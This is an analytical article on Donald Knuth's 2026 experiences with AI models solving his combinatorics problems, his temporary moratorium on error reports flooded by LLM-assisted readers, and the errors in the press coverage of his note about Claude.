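The note came out of Knuth's reading on computer vision. *Signed Skeletons* (Knuth 2020) considers solids with flat faces in which exactly three faces meet at every corner. A cube qualifies, but the Great Pyramid doesn't, because four faces meet at its top. Every edge is either convex, like the edges of a box, or concave, like the inner corner of an L-shaped block. A solid's signed skeleton consists of its corners and edges, with each edge marked as convex or concave. Anyone can read off the skeleton of a given solid.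 Knuth asked the reverse question of whether a given signed skeleton belongs to any solid.

The smallest skeleton has four corners, and Knuth believed that only the ordinary tetrahedron, with all its edges convex, could have it. The skeleton of a triangular prism, which has six corners, can have no concave edges or one, and creasing one face of a tetrahedron gives the version with one. Knuth drew a third marking that he didn't believe any solid could have, but he had no proof. The eight-corner case absorbed him for several days. He would note down markings on a Thursday that he thought were surely impossible, and by Friday or Saturday he had found coordinates for some of them. He found thirteen markings for the skeleton of a prism with a corner cut off. He believed the list was complete, "although I won't be unhappy to be proved wrong".

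He closed with five problems he thought might be open. Peter Weigel, who worked out the length of a shadow in Kagoshima, answered two in May and June 2023, telling him that a solid with whole-number coordinates exists for every possible marking and that the angles between faces can't always be multiples of 30 degrees. In the version of June 2023, Knuth still wanted an algorithm to decide which markings are possible and another to find all the essentially different solids for each one. He also asked for the smallest skeleton that can't be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and guessed that it has 14 corners.

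Knuth doesn't say in his announcement which of these points GPT-5.4 improved, or whether it found something he hadn't thought to ask. He also doesn't say what the coaching involved, and it may have gone further than Stappers's reminders to Claude about the log.

Knuth was also weaker in this field than in that of the grid problem. He writes in *Signed Skeletons* that he has always been poor at geometric intuition, and that this problem showed it more dramatically than any other he had met. So a model could improve the note without outdoing an expert in his own specialty. The May results matter more as a second case, from a different company's model in a different branch of mathematics, which makes it harder to attribute Claude's success to one lucky problem.

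Rokicki also improved the web page where readers can rotate Knuth's solids with a finger or a mouse. Knuth finds it a lot more fun to play with now. He writes that Rokicki "claims" GPT-5.4 helped with the page.

### "Help, I'm drowning!"

Knuth had long wanted more people to check his books. Further down the same news page, he lists exercises in which nobody has ever reported a mistake. He would like to think that he got them right the first time, but he had hundreds of chances to go wrong, and he fears it is more likely that "nobody has been sufficiently motivated to check the finer points out carefully". He therefore asks readers to pick one of the exercises, study the answer and write to him if they believe it is completely correct. He adds that anyone hoping for a reward should look at these exercises first.

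A reader with a language model needs much less motivation to look for errors. According to Faisal's article on the December lecture, the only source for these figures, error reports increased sharply from about May. Knuth told the audience that he had received emails listing 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and that some days brought as many as 300 reports. If each error counts as one report, two such emails could account for a day's 300 reports. At five minutes each, those would take 25 hours to check. Knuth said he had spent November trying in vain to keep up.

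He didn't dispute that the mistakes were there, in Faisal's account. He only wished that humans had found them earlier.

The top item on Knuth's news page is now headed "Help, I'm drowning!" He calls it wonderful that volunteers all over the world find his mistakes, but the rise of "AI" has brought him more reports than he can handle. He has placed a moratorium on error reports, though he still asks readers to check the difficult exercises. Apparently they may still write to him if they find an answer completely correct.

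### The moratorium

Knuth explains the new policy in a separate notice. He writes that LLMs have "increased the productivity of my readers so greatly" that reports arrive much faster than he can read them. He wants to take personal responsibility for getting everything right, so he insists on verifying everything carefully, but he says "the amount of available time is now less than zero".

He had also taken a random sample of the recent reports, and the vast majority repeated issues that other readers had already submitted. Knuth's published lists of known errors were out of date, so a reader could check the list for a book, find nothing about a mistake and, in good faith, be the fiftieth person to report it. Reading the repeats delayed his updates to the lists, which led to more repeats.

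Knuth will not look at error reports that arrive after 25 November 2026 until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the relevant book. Readers will then be able to see what he already knows, and each book can reopen separately. At the end of November, the list of books open for reports was still empty. Knuth wrote that he was swamped but hoped to add some soon, and he apologised for having made errors.

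Knuth could also have a language model identify the duplicate reports and still check the reported errors himself. Recognising that two people have reported the same wrong sign on the same page is much easier than deciding whether the sign is wrong. He doesn't mention this possibility. He may worry that a model would throw away the one report in fifty that differs slightly from the others, or he may not have had time to set it up.

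Knuth gives no numbers in the notice and doesn't say how many of the reports were correct. Repeated reports of a mistake don't prove that it is real, because many readers using the same few models could all receive the same false alarm. But Knuth writes of his readers' productivity and apologises for his errors, which he probably wouldn't do if most of the reports were wrong.

### Reactions to the notice

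Many people heard a less accurate version of the notice. In a social media post on 29 November, Matias (2026) wrote that historians of computing would remember the date, because Knuth "has ended his fifty-year program" of responding to error reports "due to an overwhelm of LLM slop". Slop is worthless text that people produce in bulk with AI. Matias linked to Knuth's notice, which shows that both claims are wrong. Knuth uses the word "temporary" in the policy's heading, and he complains about the number of reports and the repeats without calling them false or worthless.

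Matias also feared more broadly that such floods will destroy practices that connect people online, and that fear doesn't depend on either mistake. Knuth did stop reading new reports. He is 88 and has a backlog of unknown size, so a temporary halt could last a long time.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026), published the same day, described the notice accurately. It stressed that the halt was temporary and that the problem seemed to be repetition rather than invented errors. It also noted that Knuth blames readers who use LLMs and doesn't claim that autonomous agents decided to write to him. Its main point was that people who send reports become more productive, while the recipients have to do the checking.

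The same article compares Knuth with Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. On 31 January 2026, Stenberg stopped paying people who found security holes in curl, after a wave of poor AI-generated reports. More than 15% of all reports, whether or not they were written with AI, had once described real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 fewer than 5% did.

Stenberg's trouble was the opposite of Knuth's, as far as Knuth describes it. At curl, at least 19 of every 20 reports turned out not to describe a security hole. The curl programme had also paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, over $1,100 each on average, so it made sense for Stenberg to stop paying but keep accepting reports. Knuth gives out certificates from an imaginary bank. If he abolished the $2.56 reward, he would probably receive just as many reports, because people want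 the honour.

GitHub, a website where programmers share code, took a different approach in July by limiting how many reports newcomers to its own reward programme could send before they had a track record. This works against people who send rubbish, but it wouldn't help Knuth much, since a duplicate report from a trustworthy reader wastes as much of his time as one from a stranger.

Faisal writes that Knuth has suspended his "bug bounty". Knuth's notice doesn't mention the reward, but the effect is similar for now, because nobody can earn it with a report he hasn't read.

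### The Christmas lecture

Eight days after the cut-off date, Knuth gave his 30th annual Christmas lecture, titled "Claude and The Art of Computer Programming". According to the abstract on Stanford University's website, recent advances in "artificial intelligence" had led to tools that nobody could have imagined five years earlier. The tools were still unreliable a year before the lecture, but Knuth now found them "amazingly helpful". He would try to explain the current state of things from his own experience writing new material and revising the existing volumes.

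Knuth probably wrote the abstract himself, although it refers to him as "Dr. Knuth". It has his usual quotation marks, and it promises that, if time permits, he will explain the entry "Pun resisted, 62, 470." in the index to Volume 4A. (Further down, the page invites people to attend on 3 December 2065, which is presumably Stanford's mistake.)

The subject was a departure for Knuth. None of the earlier titles in *Computer Musings*, the list of his public lectures since 1992, mentions AI, and many of the lectures are about trees, spanning trees and permutations. The three Christmas lectures he gave between his 2023 letter to Wolfram and the note about Claude were about a search method called dancing cells, the components of directed graphs, and knight's tours. The new title does follow the pattern of his 2019 lecture, "Pi and The Art of Computer Programming".

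What Knuth said that night is less certain. Besides the figures for the flood, Faisal reports that an AI agent had found a deeper error in one of Knuth's proofs and suggested a fix. Faisal doesn't name the proof, so readers can't look it up. The claim is plausible, since a reader using Claude had already found a serious bug in SPIDERS.

Faisal also writes that readers were sending in answers to the research questions in Knuth's books "unprompted". This is wrong for at least the draft chapter on Hamiltonian cycles, because Knuth asks readers in its preface to send him solutions. Faisal adds that Knuth has filled a "BREAKING NEWS" section of his website with such answers. Knuth's news page has no section with this title, but the revised note on Claude has a part about the even case headed "Breaking news", which Faisal may have had in mind.

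Another reason for caution is that the two accounts may not be fully independent. hiblick, who watched the lecture and published an account of it on a personal blog the same day, remarks that Knuth has been working on his books since 1962 and has yet to start on volumes five, six or seven. Faisal's article, dated 5 December, ends with almost the same remark, which Faisal may have taken from hiblick. hiblick also enjoys the Christmas lectures for the jokes and admits to having watched earlier ones "without understanding much".

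According to Faisal, Knuth felt a shift in December 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the news page, where the first great surprise is Claude's solution in February 2026. The two accounts could both be true if Knuth noticed in December that other people's work was changing, but was surprised only when a model solved one of his own problems.

A recording of the lecture should settle most of this. Faisal expects Stanford to release one before the end of the year. That seems likely, because every December lecture since 2002 on Knuth's list is available online.

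### Which opinions had changed by December

Knuth's opinion of what the models can do rose again after the note. One result surprised him in February, and three more did in May. The abstract for the lecture later described a class of tools as helpful for the work he cares about most.

"Unreliable a year ago" suggests that Knuth now trusts the tools more, but "helpful" is a weaker word than "reliable". A list of 91 possible errors is helpful even if some of them are wrong, provided that somebody checks. Knuth still checks every one himself and would rather stop the reports than stop checking. He treated reports from human readers the same way for fifty years, so this isn't a special distrust of machines.

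It is harder to tell whether he has started to use language models himself. "His own experiences" in the abstract could naturally describe sessions with a chatbot, which would be a real change for a man who called ChatGPT "emphatically not for me". But he has also had plenty of experience receiving other people's results. In every case on his news page, someone else (Stappers, Aquino-Michaels, Rokicki or Soojin Nam) ran the model. He has certainly stopped trying to avoid the subject, though the hundreds of reports sent to him may have left him little choice.

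Of his opinions, his worries about society have the least new evidence. In November he described readers apparently sending him accurate reports of his mistakes, many of them dozens of times, with no quick way for him to deal with them. This was a different problem from the fluent falsehoods he had feared in 2023.

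## How the press reported it, from Bosnia and Serbia to Russia, Brazil and Argentina

The known coverage of Knuth's note comes mostly from English-language technology blogs and small AI news sites. There are no known reports of it in newspapers from Bosnia, Serbia, Russia, Brazil or Argentina, or in *The Economist*. Search engines index small regional papers poorly, so some regional reports may exist.

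### The five countries and their neighbours

News sites in Serbia and Russia did report other mathematical results by AI that year. On 17 July, the Serbian site Telegraf published *Veštačka inteligencija rešila NAUČNU ENIGMU staru 80 godina* (Kranjčević, 2026) under curiosities. Kranjčević wrote that AI had solved an 80-year-old scientific enigma and that mathematicians weren't happy. The enigma was Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

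*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, contrasts five pages by Claude with "a century of research". It appeared on 3 December, the day of Knuth's Christmas lecture, but it is about invariant subspaces, a topic in the mathematics of infinite-dimensional spaces. SecurityLab links it to a Spanish version on a sister site with a Latin American domain. Such news can reach Argentina without any Argentine journalist writing about it, though there is no evidence that news of Knuth's note did so.

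Both headlines lead with the age of the problem. Knuth had been working on his for a few weeks, so editors who wanted an old problem had little reason to choose it. Some English-language sites exaggerated its age.

The nearest thing to Russian-language coverage is an article on mts.kg, a site with a Kyrgyz domain. Its web address spells out a Russian headline in Latin letters, which translates roughly as "Claude showed an ability to think by solving an open mathematical problem". The article is better than that headline, since it names Stappers, gives the range of his tests (odd values from 3 to 101), limits the result to odd m and treats the rigorous proof as a separate last stage. The writer evidently worked from the body of Knuth's note, or from a summary by someone who had.

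The Israeli science site Hayadan took a more playful tone. Its article *Artificial intelligence helps solve mathematical problems that have remained open for decades* jokes that in academia, as in prison, a man whose colleagues call him "father" may open his articles however he likes. Knuth is the "father of algorithm analysis", and Hayadan correctly gives his age as 88. But the site's English text quotes him as having to change his views on "creative AI" instead of "generative AI". The usual Hebrew term for generative AI literally means "creating", so the phrase probably changed when the quotation was translated into Hebrew and back. Any later article in which Knuth doubts "creative AI" very likely derives from this one.

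### From Stanford's website to the blogs

Small changes of wording help show who copied whom. Willison (2026) posted Knuth's opening paragraph in *Quoting Donald Knuth* at 23:59:04 GMT on 3 March, late afternoon in California. He left out the last sentence, in which Knuth promises to tell the story briefly, and replaced Knuth's long dashes with hyphens.

Daring Fireball credited Willison on 8 March but printed the sentence missing from his copy, with long dashes, so its author must have opened the note or found a fuller copy. The post also called it adorable that Knuth effectively blogs by putting typeset PDFs online.

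A page by paper-clips-net (2026) expands one paragraph of Knuth's into a list of claims about AI, and adds that Claude solved the problem "independently". The page's address contains the date and title of Willison's post, and its "Overview" and "Key Arguments" look like the output of a program that summarises blogs. Knuth's opening paragraph doesn't use the word "independently" or mention Stappers, so a program that had only that paragraph could easily have added the word.

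By 5 March the story was on several sites. Mindplex had looked at both the note and Knuth's news page. Guninski (2026), in *[OT] AI Claude solves open problem unsolved by Knuth* passed on a summary from the site Toolmesh to a mailing list for users of the mathematics software Sage, commenting "The AI gonna own us all". According to Toolmesh, Claude had "independently" solved a long-standing conjecture, which prompted Knuth "to re-evaluate the role of generative AI in mathematical research".

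Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about "generative AI", and in that remark he didn't mention its role in research. AIgazine makes almost the same addition, reporting that he may revise his views on generative AI "and its role in research". Two writers could have added this independently, but more likely one copied the other or both used a third article. The wording doesn't show which came first.

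Also on 5 March, logdew called the puzzle a "30-Year Problem" in a headline. A week later, Skila AI's *Claude Opus 4.6 Cracked a 30-Year Math Problem* (2026) gave the same figure. Knuth gave no such figure, and the 1982 proof for m = 2 would have made the problem 44 years old, so the two sites probably share a source. Skila AI contradicts its headline a line or two later, where it says Knuth "spent weeks" on the conjecture.

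Other resemblances are weaker evidence. Skila AI and Virtual Uncle's *A 94 Year Old Computer Science Legend Just Got Shocked By Claude* both remark that Knuth "literally wrote the book on algorithms", but this joke would probably occur to many people writing about him. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Opus 4.6 Solves Hamiltonian Cycle Problem* says the problem was solved "not by a human mathematician" but by an AI model. HotNews' *Claude Solves Knuth's Unsolved Puzzle in 60 Minutes* (2026) makes the same contrast with "a team of PhD mathematicians". This contrast is common in writing about AI, and the two articles are otherwise different.

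On Hacker News, the user mccoyb expected experts to get the most out of such models because they know how to steer them towards the right techniques. This fits Stappers, who had worked on similar problems and knew how to test an answer. mccoyb also wondered how the models would keep up once those experts advanced science faster. The news sites seldom discussed such questions. Nothing in their articles shows that they found the story on Hacker News, and none clearly refers to a post on X.

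AI Productivity ran the story twice. The first version, *Donald Knuth Credits Claude Opus 4.6 With Solving a Math Problem*, reports a paper published "this week". The second, *Donald Knuth's Open Combinatorics Problem Solved by Claude Opus 4.6*, says Knuth published a note on 6 March, which was the date of a revision. That revision added the news that other people had by then settled the even values with OpenAI's models, but the second headline is still about Claude's hour of work.

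Press coverage resumed in December with the Christmas lecture. Faisal's headline linked the problem solved nine months earlier to a new development, the many error reports.

### What the reports got wrong

Slides on the website of a Romanian research institute put Knuth and Claude Opus 4.6 side by side on the title slide, where the authors' names normally go, although Knuth is the only author of the note. The slides also give the size of the search as 3 to the power m³, which is the number of choices for a single cycle, rather than 6 to the power m³, the number of ways to share the arcs among all three cycles.

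These are the clearest errors in the reports:

| Claim | Where | What is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth is 94 | Virtual Uncle | He was 88 |
| Knuth is 87 | AI Productivity, first report | He had turned 88 in January |
| A 30-year problem | logdew, Skila AI | Knuth had worked on it for several weeks |
| A decades-old problem from *The Art of Computer Programming* | HotNews | It arose while he was writing a future volume |
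| Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it | HotNews | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Claude solved it on 4 March | HotNews | Knuth had the news by 27 February |
| Claude worked "independently" | Toolmesh, paper-clips-net | Stappers set the task, restarted Claude and tested the result |
| Knuth published the note on 6 March | AI Productivity, second report | He dated it 28 February |
| Claude is a co-author | The Romanian slides | Knuth is the sole author |

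Knuth doesn't mention his age in the note, so everyone who printed it had to get it from somewhere else. The age of 87 may come from an older article, since he had turned 88 only seven weeks before the note. The age of 94 has no obvious explanation.

HotNews wrote on 5 March that Claude had solved the problem "yesterday". Knuth's second sentence begins "I learned yesterday", and HotNews seems to have copied the word without adjusting the date. More strangely, it named the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. A language model with old training data would tend to name the newest Claude in that data, so software may have written the article, though a careless person could have made the same mistake.

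The restriction to odd m was easier to leave out, since Knuth's opening paragraph doesn't mention it either. Headlines from the first days of March reporting that Claude had solved the problem only repeated what he wrote there. From 6 March the problem was solved for every m, but Claude Opus 4.6 had found only the rule for odd m. The later headlines are therefore wrong more about who solved the problem than about whether it was solved.

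The opening paragraph also doesn't mention Stappers. Quantum Zeitgeist and both AI Productivity reports name him, so their writers had read past it. cusy's writer had too, and correctly says that Knuth wrote the proof, whereas Rosendahl's column for TeX users credits it to the model. cusy slightly overstates the result when it reports that none of the 760 decompositions is more beautiful than Claude's. Knuth had looked at several of the others, but not all, and an anonymous correspondent had sent him a simpler one by the time cusy published this on 7 March.

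Engineer's Codex titled its article *Claude Just Solved an Open Math Problem That Had Stumped Researchers*, though the problem had stumped one man, not the whole profession. The subheading corrects this by naming Knuth, and it accurately describes Claude as "finding" a decomposition.

### Why the story spread

The clippings best support the simplest explanation, that Knuth wrote a quotable opening. "Shock!" appears in nearly every report, including those that get his age or the model wrong. The opening paragraph can also be understood on its own, because it has a famous man, a defeat, a named product and a happy ending, and readers don't need to know what a Hamiltonian cycle is. If interest in the mathematics had driven the coverage, the even case should have revived it in the second week of March, since it came with a 14-page proof written by a model, which is more unusual than a program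 that passes its tests. But cusy, Daring Fireball and Skila AI all led with Claude and Knuth's surprise.

Knuth's fame clearly mattered too, though perhaps less than programmers would expect. The words "legend" and "legendary" recur, as in AIgazine, Mindplex and the title of Virtual Uncle's post. But the writers don't assume that their readers know him. The mts.kg article has a passage headed "Who is Donald Knuth?", and so does Feldmann's *The Legend, the Problem, and "Shock! Shock!"*, a post on a site for software developers. Feldmann tells them that they have used Knuth's work today without knowing it. Kadin2048, who already knew of Knuth but had yet to finish the exercises in his first volume, was surprised to learn that he was writing another. Knuth's name seems to have first spread the story among people who recognised it, and they then had to explain him to everyone else.

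Translations of Knuth's books could have prepared readers abroad for the story, though this is a guess. VIAF, a file that links the catalogues of many national libraries, records a Russian edition of *The Art of Computer Programming* and a Portuguese edition of *Concrete Mathematics*, a textbook he wrote with two colleagues. Mansour records that Knuth is a foreign member of the Russian Academy of Sciences and has an honorary doctorate from St Petersburg. Knuth (2026), in *Curriculum Vitæ*, gives his Chinese name with its Mandarin, Japanese and Korean readings. All this shows that he has readers in many countries, but not that newspapers there covered the story. No report is known from Russia, where his ties are strongest.

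Some evidence suggests that Knuth's change of mind attracted writers, but it was seldom their main interest. logdew put it in a subtitle, and AIgazine, Toolmesh, paper-clips-net and Hayadan all mention the revised opinions, but most headlines are about the solution or his shock. Virtual Uncle added "His Word, Not Mine" to its title, which describes well how these articles used Knuth. Bloggers can call an AI system shocking without sounding like an advertisement if they are quoting an 88-year-old professor.

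The note was also short and free online, so writers like the one at Daring Fireball could check it in a minute. Kadin2048 complained of "breathless articles" and recommended the note to people who would rather skip other people's opinions, but warned that anyone without a solid undergraduate background in mathematics would be lost. The errors in the coverage fit this warning, since they are most common on points that someone who read only the first paragraph would have to guess.

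Low-effort rewriting explains much of the rest, at least in English. The shared phrases, the repeated figure of 30 years, the briefing that looks automatically generated and one site's two reports on the same note are hard to explain otherwise. The story could also have reached Bosnian or Argentine papers this way, but without an article from either country, that is speculation.

### How much a doubter's praise is worth

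People find praise more convincing when it comes from someone they expected to be critical. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable and when it stops being so.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that language models have become much better at mathematics, and then an enthusiast praises them. Enthusiasts praise new models most of the time, say with a probability of 0.9 if the models have improved and 0.6 if they haven't. The praise is 1.5 times as likely if the models have improved, so the reader should raise the estimate to 60%. Suppose instead that a doubter praises them. Doubters rarely praise new models, even when they should, say with a probability of 0.3 if the models have improved and 0.02 if they haven't. This praise is 15 times as likely if the models have improved, so the reader should go from 50% to about 94%.

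Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters here, and for Knuth it is probably lower than 15, because he had already called ChatGPT's answers "extremely impressive" in 2023 and he enjoys being surprised. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio is 5 and the reader ends up at 83%, which is still far higher than the enthusiast could bring them.

Reading Knuth's paragraph on ten news sites is no more evidence than reading it once, because the sites were going to copy it whether or not he was right. But a second doubter who reached the same view independently would raise the reader's confidence from 94% to more than 99%.

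The effect is weaker still because reporters look for converts and don't write about doubters who haven't changed their minds. Imagine 50 well-known doubters, each with a 2% chance of praising the models even if the models haven't improved. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If the models have improved, it is practically certain. A reader who learns only that *some* famous doubter has changed their mind should therefore multiply the odds that the models have improved by about 1.6. This raises a 50% probability to 61%, almost the same as after the enthusiast's praise.

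### Research on unexpected advice

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Students read statements about the courts that supposedly came from either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

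Knuth was already well respected and had no obvious stake in whether AI succeeds or fails. He gave up a little pride by announcing that a program had found an answer before he did. The experiment also measured changes in opinion, and people can change their minds a lot in favour of a false conclusion.

Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) presents a mathematical model of a political leader who must choose between two options and can consult an adviser. An adviser known to lean towards one option will usually recommend it, so the leader learns little from that. A recommendation of the other option is rare and very informative, so a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one. The figure of 15 above rests on the same reasoning, and both depend on knowing the adviser's bias in advance. Many reports made Knuth out to be a firmer sceptic than he was, and so overstated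 the value of his advice.

The study closest to Knuth's case is about genetically modified food. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019), by Lyons, Hasell, Tallapragada and colleagues, used video of Mark Lynas, a British environmental campaigner who once opposed genetically modified crops but later supported them. Some participants saw him simply argue for the crops, while others saw him describe how he had changed his mind. The conversion story improved attitudes more than the plain argument did.

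Participants who heard the conversion story thought the argument was stronger, and this explained the effect better than any credibility Lynas gained by admitting his mistake. If the same holds for Knuth, his readers may have thought Claude's result was more impressive than they would have if someone else had reported the same facts. That would be a mistake about the mathematics, and an easy one to make for people who had seen only the first paragraph, which contains no argument to assess.

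The evidence that Claude's rule is correct does not depend on Knuth's reputation. Anyone can follow the rule by hand for m = 3, and Kim Morrison's Lean version of the proof would pass Lean's check whoever had asked the question. Knuth's involvement does help show how hard the problem was. He had tried for several weeks to find a general construction and failed, which is worth knowing because of his expertise in such problems, not his fame.
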